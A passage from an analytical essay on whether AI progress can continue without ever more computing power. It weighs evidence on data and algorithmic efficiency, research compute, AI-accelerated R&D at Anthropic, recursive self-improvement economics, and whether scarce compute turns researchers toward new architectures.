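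Patel and Han then trained combinations of recipes and text, such as an old recipe on new text, with up to 10^19 operations per model. They compared the models using OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks with mostly multiple-choice questions. They didn't compare losses because each model does best on text like its training text. Benchmark scores are noisier than losses, so they repeated runs from different random starting points.

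At 10^19 training operations, six years of improvements in text made training 12.0 times as efficient, and improvements in recipes over the same period made it 3.7 times as efficient. Adding one fixed amount for the text and another for the recipe accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores, so better text helped an old recipe about as much as a new one.

Patel and Han estimate that the data gain was 3.24 times the model gain. This ratio overstates the difference, because efficiency gains multiply. The combined gain is about 44-fold, and on a logarithmic scale data contributed about 65 percent of it and models 35 percent.

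| Source of the gain | Six-year gain | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipes | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | 44 | 1.88 |

Even the combined rate is well below threefold a year. One reason may be that the experiment starts from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it misses the largest single gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

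Another problem is that these runs were small. Chinchilla used almost 60,000 times as much compute as the largest of them. Patel and Han give several reasons why data quality might matter less in large models. A small model has little capacity, so useless pages take up room that useful ones could have filled. A large model has capacity to spare and may do better with a huge, messy collection than with a small, clean one.

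Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a company that filters too hard has to repeat the remaining text dozens of times in training. This is a serious problem for the leading companies, which train on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla recipe recommends. They do so because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run, both when serving customers and during reinforcement learning.

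Better recipes probably matter more in large models, where some of them keep training stable. Both effects may make data's share of the gain smaller at the frontier than in this experiment.

Synthetic text could push it back up. A company that can generate good text has a source of improvement that Patel and Han didn't test.

### Claude models trained with under 10^26 operations

Anthropic's post of 4 December 2026 gave outsiders new information about frontier models. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been so fast in recent years that it accounted for most of the growth in models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish,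 added that many took far fewer and that people tend to overestimate the number.

At the chip price used earlier for Grok 4, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. Anthropic earned that much in less than a day in the third quarter of 2026. The final training run of such a model was therefore far below the economic limit, although that run is only part of a new model's cost.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, notes that the limit of 10^26 includes reinforcement learning. That rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that Anthropic had kept pretraining small and moved the missing compute to a later stage of the same model's training.

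In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He thinks that Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's largest models, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, and he now considers a figure around a quarter of that. Efficiency is estimated as a residual, so if outsiders overestimated a model's compute by a factor of four, they underestimated its efficiency by the same factor. The yearly rate changes only if the error grew over time, because an equal overestimate for every model cancels out.

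According to 机器之心, Kaplan said that if AI research keeps getting more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

### Whether the field was living on scale

The yearly estimates can be compared with the growth in training compute, which Our World in Data puts at about 4.3-fold a year for notable AI models since 2010. The highest estimate in its chart is now about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is less than twice the estimate for Grok 4, released 14 months earlier, and implies growth of only 1.7-fold a year. The 1.7-fold rate is very rough, because about half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no compute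 estimate.

The table shows how much of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, came from better methods at each of these rates.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Share if compute grows 4.3-fold | Share if compute grows 1.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 67% |
| 6 | 55% | 77% |
| 10 | 61% | 81% |

In the top left case, compute contributes somewhat more than methods, in line with the 2024 estimate. In every other case, methods contribute more. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that 60 to 80 percent of overall AI progress is due to better algorithms, counting increased spending on data separately. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research and development comes from efficiency gains rather than more compute.

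These shares slightly overstate the contribution of methods. The table credits them with gains that appeared only because training runs grew, such as the difference between 3.3 and 2.5 in Davidson's example. Sutskever's "age of scaling" fairly describes where the money went from 2020 to 2025, but researchers were also making each operation several times more effective every year, so a turn to ideas would continue work already under way.

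### Which ideas they were

Kaplan's statement doesn't show how much of this came from architecture. "Algorithmic progress" in this sense usually means all improvement not explained by added compute, including gains from better data, and the published accounts of his post don't give separate figures for each source.

Where the evidence separates the sources of progress, architecture accounts for a modest part of the gains since 2019. In Patel and Han's experiment, the 3.7-fold gain from model recipes includes architecture and every other choice about how to set up and train the network. Olmo Hybrid's 1.5-fold gain on web text is roughly what an average year of better data achieved in Patel and Han's small models, though the two studies used different measures and very different amounts of compute.

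Reinforcement learning is an even clearer case of a new training method producing gains that might have come from a new architecture. It helped o1 far outscore GPT-4o, even though the two had the same pretraining loss. The efficiency studies based on pretraining don't measure any of that gain.

Architecture accounts for more of the progress if the years before 2019 are included, because Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer architecture with most of the efficiency gained since the LSTM. Architecture may thus matter a great deal on rare occasions and fairly little in between. Six years of data from a quieter period can't show whether or when another such occasion will come.

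The main source of gains in that period may also be harder to repeat. A company can move only once from pages that Reddit users liked to a well-filtered scrape of the whole web, and filtering a fixed stock of text gets less useful as the filters improve. Patel and Han write that if synthetic text adds little, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall. They have no particular reason to expect that, but they consider the question crucial to investigate.

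## Whether new ideas can be found without more computing power

Once the gains from better-filtered text run out, researchers will have to find new ones, and the fifth premise is that they can do this without ever more compute. But research itself uses a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs. The rest went to experiments, meaning training that didn't directly shape a released model. If all of those experiments are necessary, an economic limit on compute would slow the search for new methods as well as the growth of models.

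### What it took to develop 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute was used to develop 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail. The innovations range from changes in architecture to ways of spreading a training run over many chips. For each one, Barnett added up the estimated compute for every model trained in the original paper. He also recorded how many operations per second the researchers' hardware could perform.

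Most of the totals are small. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. At the chip price used earlier for Grok 4, they would cost less than $60 today. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training compute, because they made a calculation faster without changing its result. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory needs among chips, took a negligible number of operations but almost 600 times the hardware capacity of the transformer experiments.

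Leaving out the nine, the compute used to develop a new innovation has since grown about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.9 to 3.4, while hardware capacity roughly doubled each year. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. But the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year over much of this period, so the compute needed for an innovation fell relative to the compute used to train the models that would use it.

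Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under a legal cap on compute. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half, and so would a cap of eight H100 chips. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation (again excluding those with negligible compute) will take about 10^24 operations, or $1.4 million at the same chip price. A company that had given up on ever-larger training runs could easily afford that.

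The catalogue contains only successes, so a team that tried fifty designs and published one may appear to have used a fiftieth of its actual compute. It also omits much of the later work that showed whether a method still helped in larger models, and everything that closed companies did not publish. On the other hand, researchers tend to run larger experiments when they have more hardware, so some of the growth in the compute used may reflect greater access to it rather than harder problems. Barnett's figures are therefore good evidence that useful ideas can be demonstrated with little compute, but weaker evidence that the whole search for them takes little compute.

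### A forecast that ties progress to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a much less hopeful result by considering all of a company's research compute together. Their measure of progress is METR's time horizon for software tasks, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. Two equations connect these trends:

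$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute and $A$ is the efficiency of the methods, so $AC$ is effective compute. $E$ is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much more experiments speed up discovery, and $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as methods improve. (These exponents are unrelated to those in the earlier scaling laws.)

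Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. That rate can stay constant only if $A^{\beta}$ grows as fast as $E^{\lambda}$. Writing $g$ for growth rates, this gives

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E.$$

Steady progress in methods therefore requires steady growth in experiments. Suppose $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and that efficiency has been tripling every year along with experimental compute. If experimental compute then stops growing, efficiency rises by a fixed amount each year rather than tripling. After five years, methods are 6.5 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 243 times if the tripling had continued.

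Whitfill and colleagues next assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, $g$. Effective compute then grows at $(1 + \lambda/\beta)g$. Because the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, the function $F$ must have behaved like a power law with some exponent $\gamma$, and

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g.$$

If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. In this model, slower growth in compute holds back both the training runs and the research that would have made them more efficient.

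Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law against the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family share nearly the same methods but differ in training compute. After allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in estimated time horizons, although the largest models fell somewhat below the line. Adjusting for how well each model divided its compute between parameters and text raised the figure to 95 percent. The researchers don't consider this decisive because they tested only two families.

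They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would be able to complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the growth needed for a harder milestone comes after the slowdown. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are longer, and week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

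The forecast leaves out research labour. An appendix adds it back, using weights estimated for OpenAI and assuming that staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50, so including human researchers changes the forecast little, though AI researchers could change it much more. Whitfill and colleagues say their model stops applying if AI labour starts to drive progress without more compute.

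That may have begun to happen in 2026. In the METR estimate from November mentioned earlier, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, nearly twice as fast as in the period the model was fitted to. If compute grew fourfold a year in that period, then under the formula it would have to grow about fifteenfold a year to explain the faster doubling. Epoch AI's estimates for the leading companies, which run to the end of 2025, show nothing close to that. Unless research compute grew far faster in 2026 than outsiders know, something else was also speeding up progress.

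### Methods that need larger runs to pay off

The forecast treats an efficiency gain as equally useful at every scale. The switch to transformers shows that this can be wrong, since its advantage over the LSTM kept growing with compute. An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues considers what such methods imply if compute stops growing. The usual assumption is that ability equals $A \times T$, where $A$ is again the efficiency of the methods and $T$ is training compute. Their deliberately extreme alternative is

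$$\text{ability} = \min(A,T) \times T.$$

Suppose $T$ stays at 100. Improving $A$ from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving it again to 1,000 adds nothing. If compute then doubles to 200, ability quadruples to 40,000, because part of the second improvement in $A$ now has an effect. Under this formula, a company with fixed compute could keep making discoveries after its models had stopped improving.

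The period since 2017 looks like a milder case of this, because efficiency would have risen far less if training runs had stayed small. Forethought adds that nearly all of the gain that small runs would still have produced came from the switch to transformers. Without a change like that, progress at fixed compute would have been even slower.

However, methods that work best in large runs may have dominated because companies kept planning larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers with little compute have no reason to look for a method that is useful only with a lot of it, and couldn't confirm that it worked if they found one. If compute budgets stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed budget, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. If it happened, much of the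 fifth premise would still hold, but this can't be tested against the record since 2017 because frontier compute grew throughout.

Large experiments also make good ideas easier to recognize. A method with a twofold advantage in a small run can lose to an older design that researchers have spent years tuning. If that advantage grew to a hundredfold in a larger run, even a clumsy implementation would win. Small runs can also favour the wrong idea, such as text filtering that is too strict for a large model.

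The transformer was a fortunate case because its advantage already showed in small training runs. An architecture that outperforms existing ones only above 10^24 operations would be much harder to find with a fixed amount of computing power.

### When AI does more of the research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on AI research labour. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

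The doubling is uncertain, as the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the assessment most relevant to the fifth premise, which is whether a shortage of compute for experiments would be a bottleneck.

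Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if the estimate is right, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Suppose better methods and larger training runs each contributed half of past progress. To double the overall rate of progress without faster compute growth, methods have to improve three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour.

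Cotra estimates the required increase at four- to ninefold, then raises it to roughly tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a similar ratio, in which researchers working four times as fast make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast.

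These calculations assume that experimental compute didn't grow faster too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts this, because a company whose researchers speed up has a strong reason to buy them more compute for testing their ideas. He uses a formula from Redwood Research:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

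If AI increases labour tenfold and the company also increases research compute tenfold, labour accounts for 55 percent of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that share by METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent for AI, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from ideas alone came from running more experiments.

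### Whether labour can replace experiments

Under Tadepalli's formula, more labour can always make up for a lack of compute, but tripling the rate of progress with fixed research compute takes about 7.4 times the labour. Other formulas allow much less substitution. If a research team spent 55 percent of its time thinking and programming and 45 percent waiting for results, AI that did all the thinking and programming instantly would make the team at most 2.2 times as fast, because the waiting would still take 45 percent of the original time.

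The table compares the two cases with compute held fixed.

| Increase in research labour | Speed-up if labour can replace compute | Speed-up if experiments must still run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.2 |

Cotra estimates that Anthropic's methods were improving two to three times as fast as before, which is near the limit for the waiting team. If they did improve three times as fast and Anthropic's experimental compute grew no faster than before, labour must have replaced some experiments. If experimental compute also grew faster, the waiting-team formula could still be right. Cunningham and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to measure this substitution of labour for compute from price changes as inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the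 compute, or both.

Better judgement is one way labour could replace compute, because a team that can predict which ideas will fail doesn't have to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Claude models released in 2025 did so 50 percent of the time. Still, good judgement about familiar kinds of experiment may not carry over to a new architecture, which has few past results to learn from.

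### Diminishing returns to AI research

Cheap labour could also become less useful as ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues examine this as a problem of recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. They ask how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating when compute and human staff don't grow.

In their calibration, methods have become three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also tripled. A 10 percent increase in research effort therefore eventually makes methods about 10 percent more efficient, which adds about 0.6 points on the ECI. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.6 points must raise research effort by another 10 percent, or about 15 percent per point.

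The best available figure was about 9 percent per ECI point, based on Anthropic engineers' reports of a fourfold speed-up from AI after a 16-point rise. At that rate, an initial 10 percent increase in research effort leads to a further increase of 5.6 percent, then 3 percent, and then less each time. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the effect per point has been rising.

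Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, puts the gap at a factor of 5 to 10. The difference from Cunningham's result depends at least partly on how much AI speeds up researchers. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those figures replace the fourfold one, the loop would need to be about four to seven times stronger. Naam argues that maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues instead that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns.

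Naam wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, is evidence against that, at least for Anthropic. It doesn't refute the rest of the case, because a company can speed up for a while by adding AI labour and compute even if the loop can't sustain itself.

The fifth premise could also hold without a self-sustaining loop. In Cunningham's calculation, the 10 percent increase and the smaller ones that follow it add up to about 23 percent. So a fading loop would still more than double the value of each increase in human research effort, although progress at fixed compute would gradually slow.

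### Cheap labour and scarce experiments

AI agents seem to help most with research problems where answers are cheap to test. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. METR estimated that each further 1 percent of speed from human contributors cost about $2,500, with returns that diminished much more slowly than the agents' did. The agents' results came from a single run, and stronger agents or a different set-up might do better.

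The gain from speeding up one part of training is also limited. If two processes each use half of the compute, eliminating the compute used by one only doubles overall efficiency. AI could quickly improve the software that runs the chips, because each test takes minutes, but progress in architecture depends on long training runs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help less with architecture. This weakens the case for a return to new architectures more than the case for a return to ideas in general.

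Barnett's results therefore apply only partly where research labour is cheap. Testing a good idea should take about the same compute whoever thought of it. But AI can propose far more ideas than people can, and failed tests, which Barnett's catalogue leaves out, could come to use most of the compute. Better judgement would reduce the number of failures, and a quarter of the innovations in the catalogue needed almost no training compute.

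Plentiful labour could make the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues more or less accurate, depending on whether labour can replace experiments. The forecast assumes that only compute limits research, which becomes more realistic if labour can't replace them. If it can, their appendix shows that with AI labour growing tenfold a year, the time horizon would keep growing at about 70 percent of its former rate even if compute stopped growing. The stagnation in Cunningham's extreme formula would remain however cheap labour became, unless researchers found methods better suited to smaller runs.

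Tenfold growth in AI labour would be hard to sustain on a fixed number of chips, because AI systems that do research also run on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Once a company's compute stops growing, it can run more AI researchers only by reducing the compute each one uses or by taking chips from experiments and training.

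## Whether costly computing power turns research toward new ideas

A company short of chips has a reason to look for better methods, but it may not look for radically different ones. The last premise is that researchers and funders will turn to new architectures and ideas once larger training runs cost more than they return.

### What economists expect when an input becomes expensive

The theory of induced innovation goes back to John Hicks, who argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. High wages, for example, encourage labour-saving machines. The main inputs to AI research are compute and labour, and AI agents are making labour cheaper, so Hicks's theory predicts methods that use more labour to save compute.

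Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) adds a complication. Scarcity makes each unit of an input more valuable to save, but it also leaves fewer units for an invention to improve. In Acemoglu's model, with existing methods held fixed, the profit from improving compute relative to the profit from improving labour is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}.$$

$C$ and $L$ are the amounts of compute and labour, and $\sigma$ measures how easily one can replace the other. If compute halves relative to labour, the relative profit from improving compute doubles when $\sigma$ is 0.5, stays the same when $\sigma$ is 1, and falls by 29 percent when $\sigma$ is 2.

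The research team described earlier, which has to wait for its experiments however fast it thinks, corresponds to a $\sigma$ of 0.5, while the formula in which labour can always make up for missing compute corresponds to a $\sigma$ of 1. So the incentive to save compute grows most when labour is a poor replacement for experiments, which is also when savings are hardest to find. Acemoglu's model describes a whole economy, so it is only a rough guide to AI companies.

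Walker Hanlon's 2015 study of the British cotton industry gives an example of such inventions. When the American Civil War cut off American cotton, the mills had to rely more on Indian cotton, which was harder to clean and prepare. In response, inventors patented many machines that did this better, and the mills kept spinning cotton.

The theory therefore predicts cheaper ways of doing the same thing. A method that trains a transformer with half the chips would fully fit this prediction, so the theory alone is not a reason to expect a new paradigm.

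### Sutskever's case for a return to research

Sutskever told Patel that the pretraining recipe was a low-risk investment, because companies knew that more data and compute would produce a better model, while money spent on research might produce nothing. Everyone therefore followed the recipe, and the field ended up with "more companies than ideas". But pretraining data is finite, and Sutskever doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

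Sutskever thinks research can return because compute is now plentiful, and high costs play almost no part in his argument. He said that people in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked the computing power to demonstrate them convincingly. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, used two GPUs, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Today's companies have far more GPUs.

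Patel objected that the transformer became dominant only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. He asked how Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company Sutskever co-founded, would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer. By public estimates, OpenAI spent $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that larger companies spread their compute over many products and projects, and that a really different method can be shown to work without the largest scale.

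Sutskever's most fundamental reason is that models generalize much worse than people. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have prepared people to see and move, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning, which researchers could find.

Leading models train on far more text than children hear. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. Leading models use 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as much, and the best recipe for repeated text described earlier was equivalent to only a fivefold increase in data. Children also learn from seeing, touching and being corrected, so word counts exaggerate the gap, but this probably doesn't explain all of it.

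### Sutskever's claim after a year

Sutskever had announced a similar change in 2024, when he told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that the field was back in "the age of wonder and discovery". *Is AI progress slowing down?*, a December 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, quotes the remark and argues that it was premature to declare model scaling dead. A year later, Sutskever said instead that the age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025.

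Events in 2026 support part of what he told Patel. According to Anthropic, better methods produced most of the recent growth in capabilities, and most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But these gains came from companies that were also buying as much compute as they could. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster than before, and its models solved open mathematics problems. As far as outsiders can tell, none of this required a new way of learning, although the leading companies don't publish their architectures.

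This doesn't refute Sutskever, who expected existing methods to keep improving and thought a system that learns like a person was 5 to 20 years away. A model can solve a famous problem and still need far more examples than a person to learn something new, so better scores don't show whether it learns like a person. A test of that would have to compare how much people and models improve after the same small amount of practice on an unfamiliar task.

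Some of the disagreement is about what "scaling" means. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* points out that the word has meant increasing parameters, then data, and later reinforcement learning and answer-time compute. In that broad sense, the age of scaling never ended. Sutskever said he wouldn't call the growth of reinforcement learning "scaling", and would instead ask whether it was the most productive use of the compute.

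### Hooker's essay and the Stanford panel

Sara Hooker, a former vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, comes closer to the sixth premise. In her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that extra training compute has become an unreliable way to improve performance. She attributes much of the recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as distillation, step-by-step reasoning and letting a model look up documents. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, quotes her as saying that less reliable gains from compute make the work of computer scientists "interesting again".

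Her main evidence is that small models now outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 180B, for example, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, which has 22 times as many parameters. But a small model doesn't always take little compute to train. The rule $C \approx 6ND$ gives these figures for three of the models:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
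| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |

Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but training it took about a fifth of Falcon's compute and almost twice BLOOM's. The fivefold saving over Falcon is real progress, but the rest of the difference in size came from training a small model on much more text. Hooker's examples are therefore strong evidence against judging models by their number of parameters, but weaker evidence against judging them by compute.

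The Stanford panel that published its report in November 2026 reached a similar view, but this isn't independent support, because Hooker was one of the panel's 12 members, as Constantin notes. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's main conclusions, the first of which is that shortages of data and compute are shifting the frontier "toward reasoning and inference-time compute". This shift is mostly from one use of compute to another. The panel also expects smarter algorithms and smaller models, but these don't require giving up the transformer.

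Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the announcement of a talk by the panel's chair, raises the question of why AI experts underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

### "The Bitter Lesson" when budgets stop growing

Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) is the best-known argument against relying on clever ideas. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes a pattern in decades of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use much more compute overtakes it. In chess, programs that searched through huge numbers of moves beat programs built around human strategy. In speech recognition and computer vision, methods that learned from data replaced rules and features that people had designed.

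Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed. How quickly compute grows therefore matters. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make training five times as efficient. A rival who keeps the old method but increases compute 4.3-fold a year, the long-run trend for notable models, catches up in 13 months. If the rival's budget is flat and compute grows only 1.37-fold a year as chips improve, catching up takes about five years. Slower growth would let good ideas keep their advantage for longer, even if Sutton is right about the long run.

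Sutton's lesson doesn't count against new architectures in general, either. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats scaling laws as a way of quantifying the lesson, and adds that better architectures and training algorithms have steeper scaling laws. The transformer succeeded partly because it made good use of more compute. Sutton's argument suggests that the new ideas that succeed will be those that benefit most from scale. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) similarly concludes that even if growth in compute slows, the most capable models will probably still be those that can use a lot of it. A successful new architecture might therefore quickly lead companies back to larger training runs.

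### The cost and risk of replacing the transformer

A better design can also lose because it doesn't suit existing chips. Hooker made this argument in an earlier paper, "The Hardware Lottery". MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism* summarizes it as the claim that progress often depends on what runs best on the available hardware, whatever the scientific merits. AI chips are fastest at multiplying large grids of numbers, and engineers have spent years tuning software so that transformers do mostly that.

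If a chip reaches 40 percent of its maximum speed on a transformer but 15 percent on a new design, the new design has to reach the same result with 2.7 times fewer operations to break even. Olmo Hybrid's 1.5-fold gain on web text would disappear if the hybrid ran at less than two thirds of the transformer's speed.

Switching to a new design is also risky. By the estimates used earlier, the largest training run of 2027 would cost about $9.3 billion. A design that is 1.5 times as efficient would achieve the same result for $6.2 billion, saving $3.1 billion. But if the new design fails at full scale, the company loses the $6.2 billion and must still pay $9.3 billion for a run with the old design. Switching is therefore worth the risk only if the chance of failure is below one in three.

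More expensive compute doesn't change that threshold, because the possible saving and the possible loss grow in proportion. But it does make the fixed costs of switching, such as rewriting software, easier to justify. On a $100 million run, the same design would save only $33 million to set against those costs. A company that couldn't survive a failed run, however, would become more cautious as runs got more expensive. In practice, companies would test the design at intermediate sizes and stop a failing run early, so the acceptable chance of failure is probably higher than one in three, although each test also takes compute.

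OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5 shows a less risky response to high costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI discontinued the model although it had improved as the scaling laws predicted. GPT-4.5 was expensive to run, and at launch OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for each input token as for GPT-4o. The company's next big gains came from reasoning models. Using reinforcement learning on the scale these models required was new, but OpenAI could apply it to pretrained networks it already knew how to build.

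### A study of 7.2 million papers

Researchers who want to leave the transformer may find fewer alternatives to start from. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers in English from 1990 to 2025. They picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and measured how unevenly papers were spread over the keywords each year, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and close to 1 if a few dominate. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and then rose to 0.33 by 2025. Over the same eight years, AI's share of the papers grew from 40 to over 55 percent.

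Lu and colleagues also sorted researchers into AI, systems and theory according to what they mostly published each year. Of almost 919,000 moves between these subfields, 53.8 percent ended in AI. That share could have been as high as 50 percent even if as many people had left AI as joined it. At 53.8 percent, AI had a net gain of at least about 70,000 moves, and the researchers found a net gain in every year.

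The researchers used nouns to track ideas. A noun counted as an established idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without meeting that standard. New ideas surged after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then became rarer. The researchers also fitted an S-shaped curve to the number of active ideas in each period. Each breakthrough raised the curve's ceiling, but the number of ideas later fell slightly below it after AlexNet and far below it after the transformer. They found a similar cycle in structural biology.

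Lu and colleagues conclude that bigger breakthroughs capture a larger share of attention, which reduces the variety that the next breakthrough needs. They see early signs of the same decline since the arrival of large language models, but say that too few years have passed since 2022 to be definite.

Popular AI (2026), however, objects in *Study of 7.2 million papers* that a noun isn't the same as an idea. Researchers can describe a new method in familiar words, and the transformer's central operation is called "attention". Popular AI adds that computing capacity, investment and commercial demand all grew over the same years, so the study can't show that the transformer caused the narrowing. The study also leaves out unpublished work inside companies, where much of the relevant research now happens.

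The data come from a period when compute budgets were growing quickly, so they can't show what researchers do when growth stops. If attention has narrowed as much as the keywords suggest, a turn to new ideas would probably start slowly, because few people would have experience with the alternatives.

### What DeepSeek did with restricted chips

China is the closest thing to a natural experiment, because US export rules have restricted sales of the best AI chips there since October 2022. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

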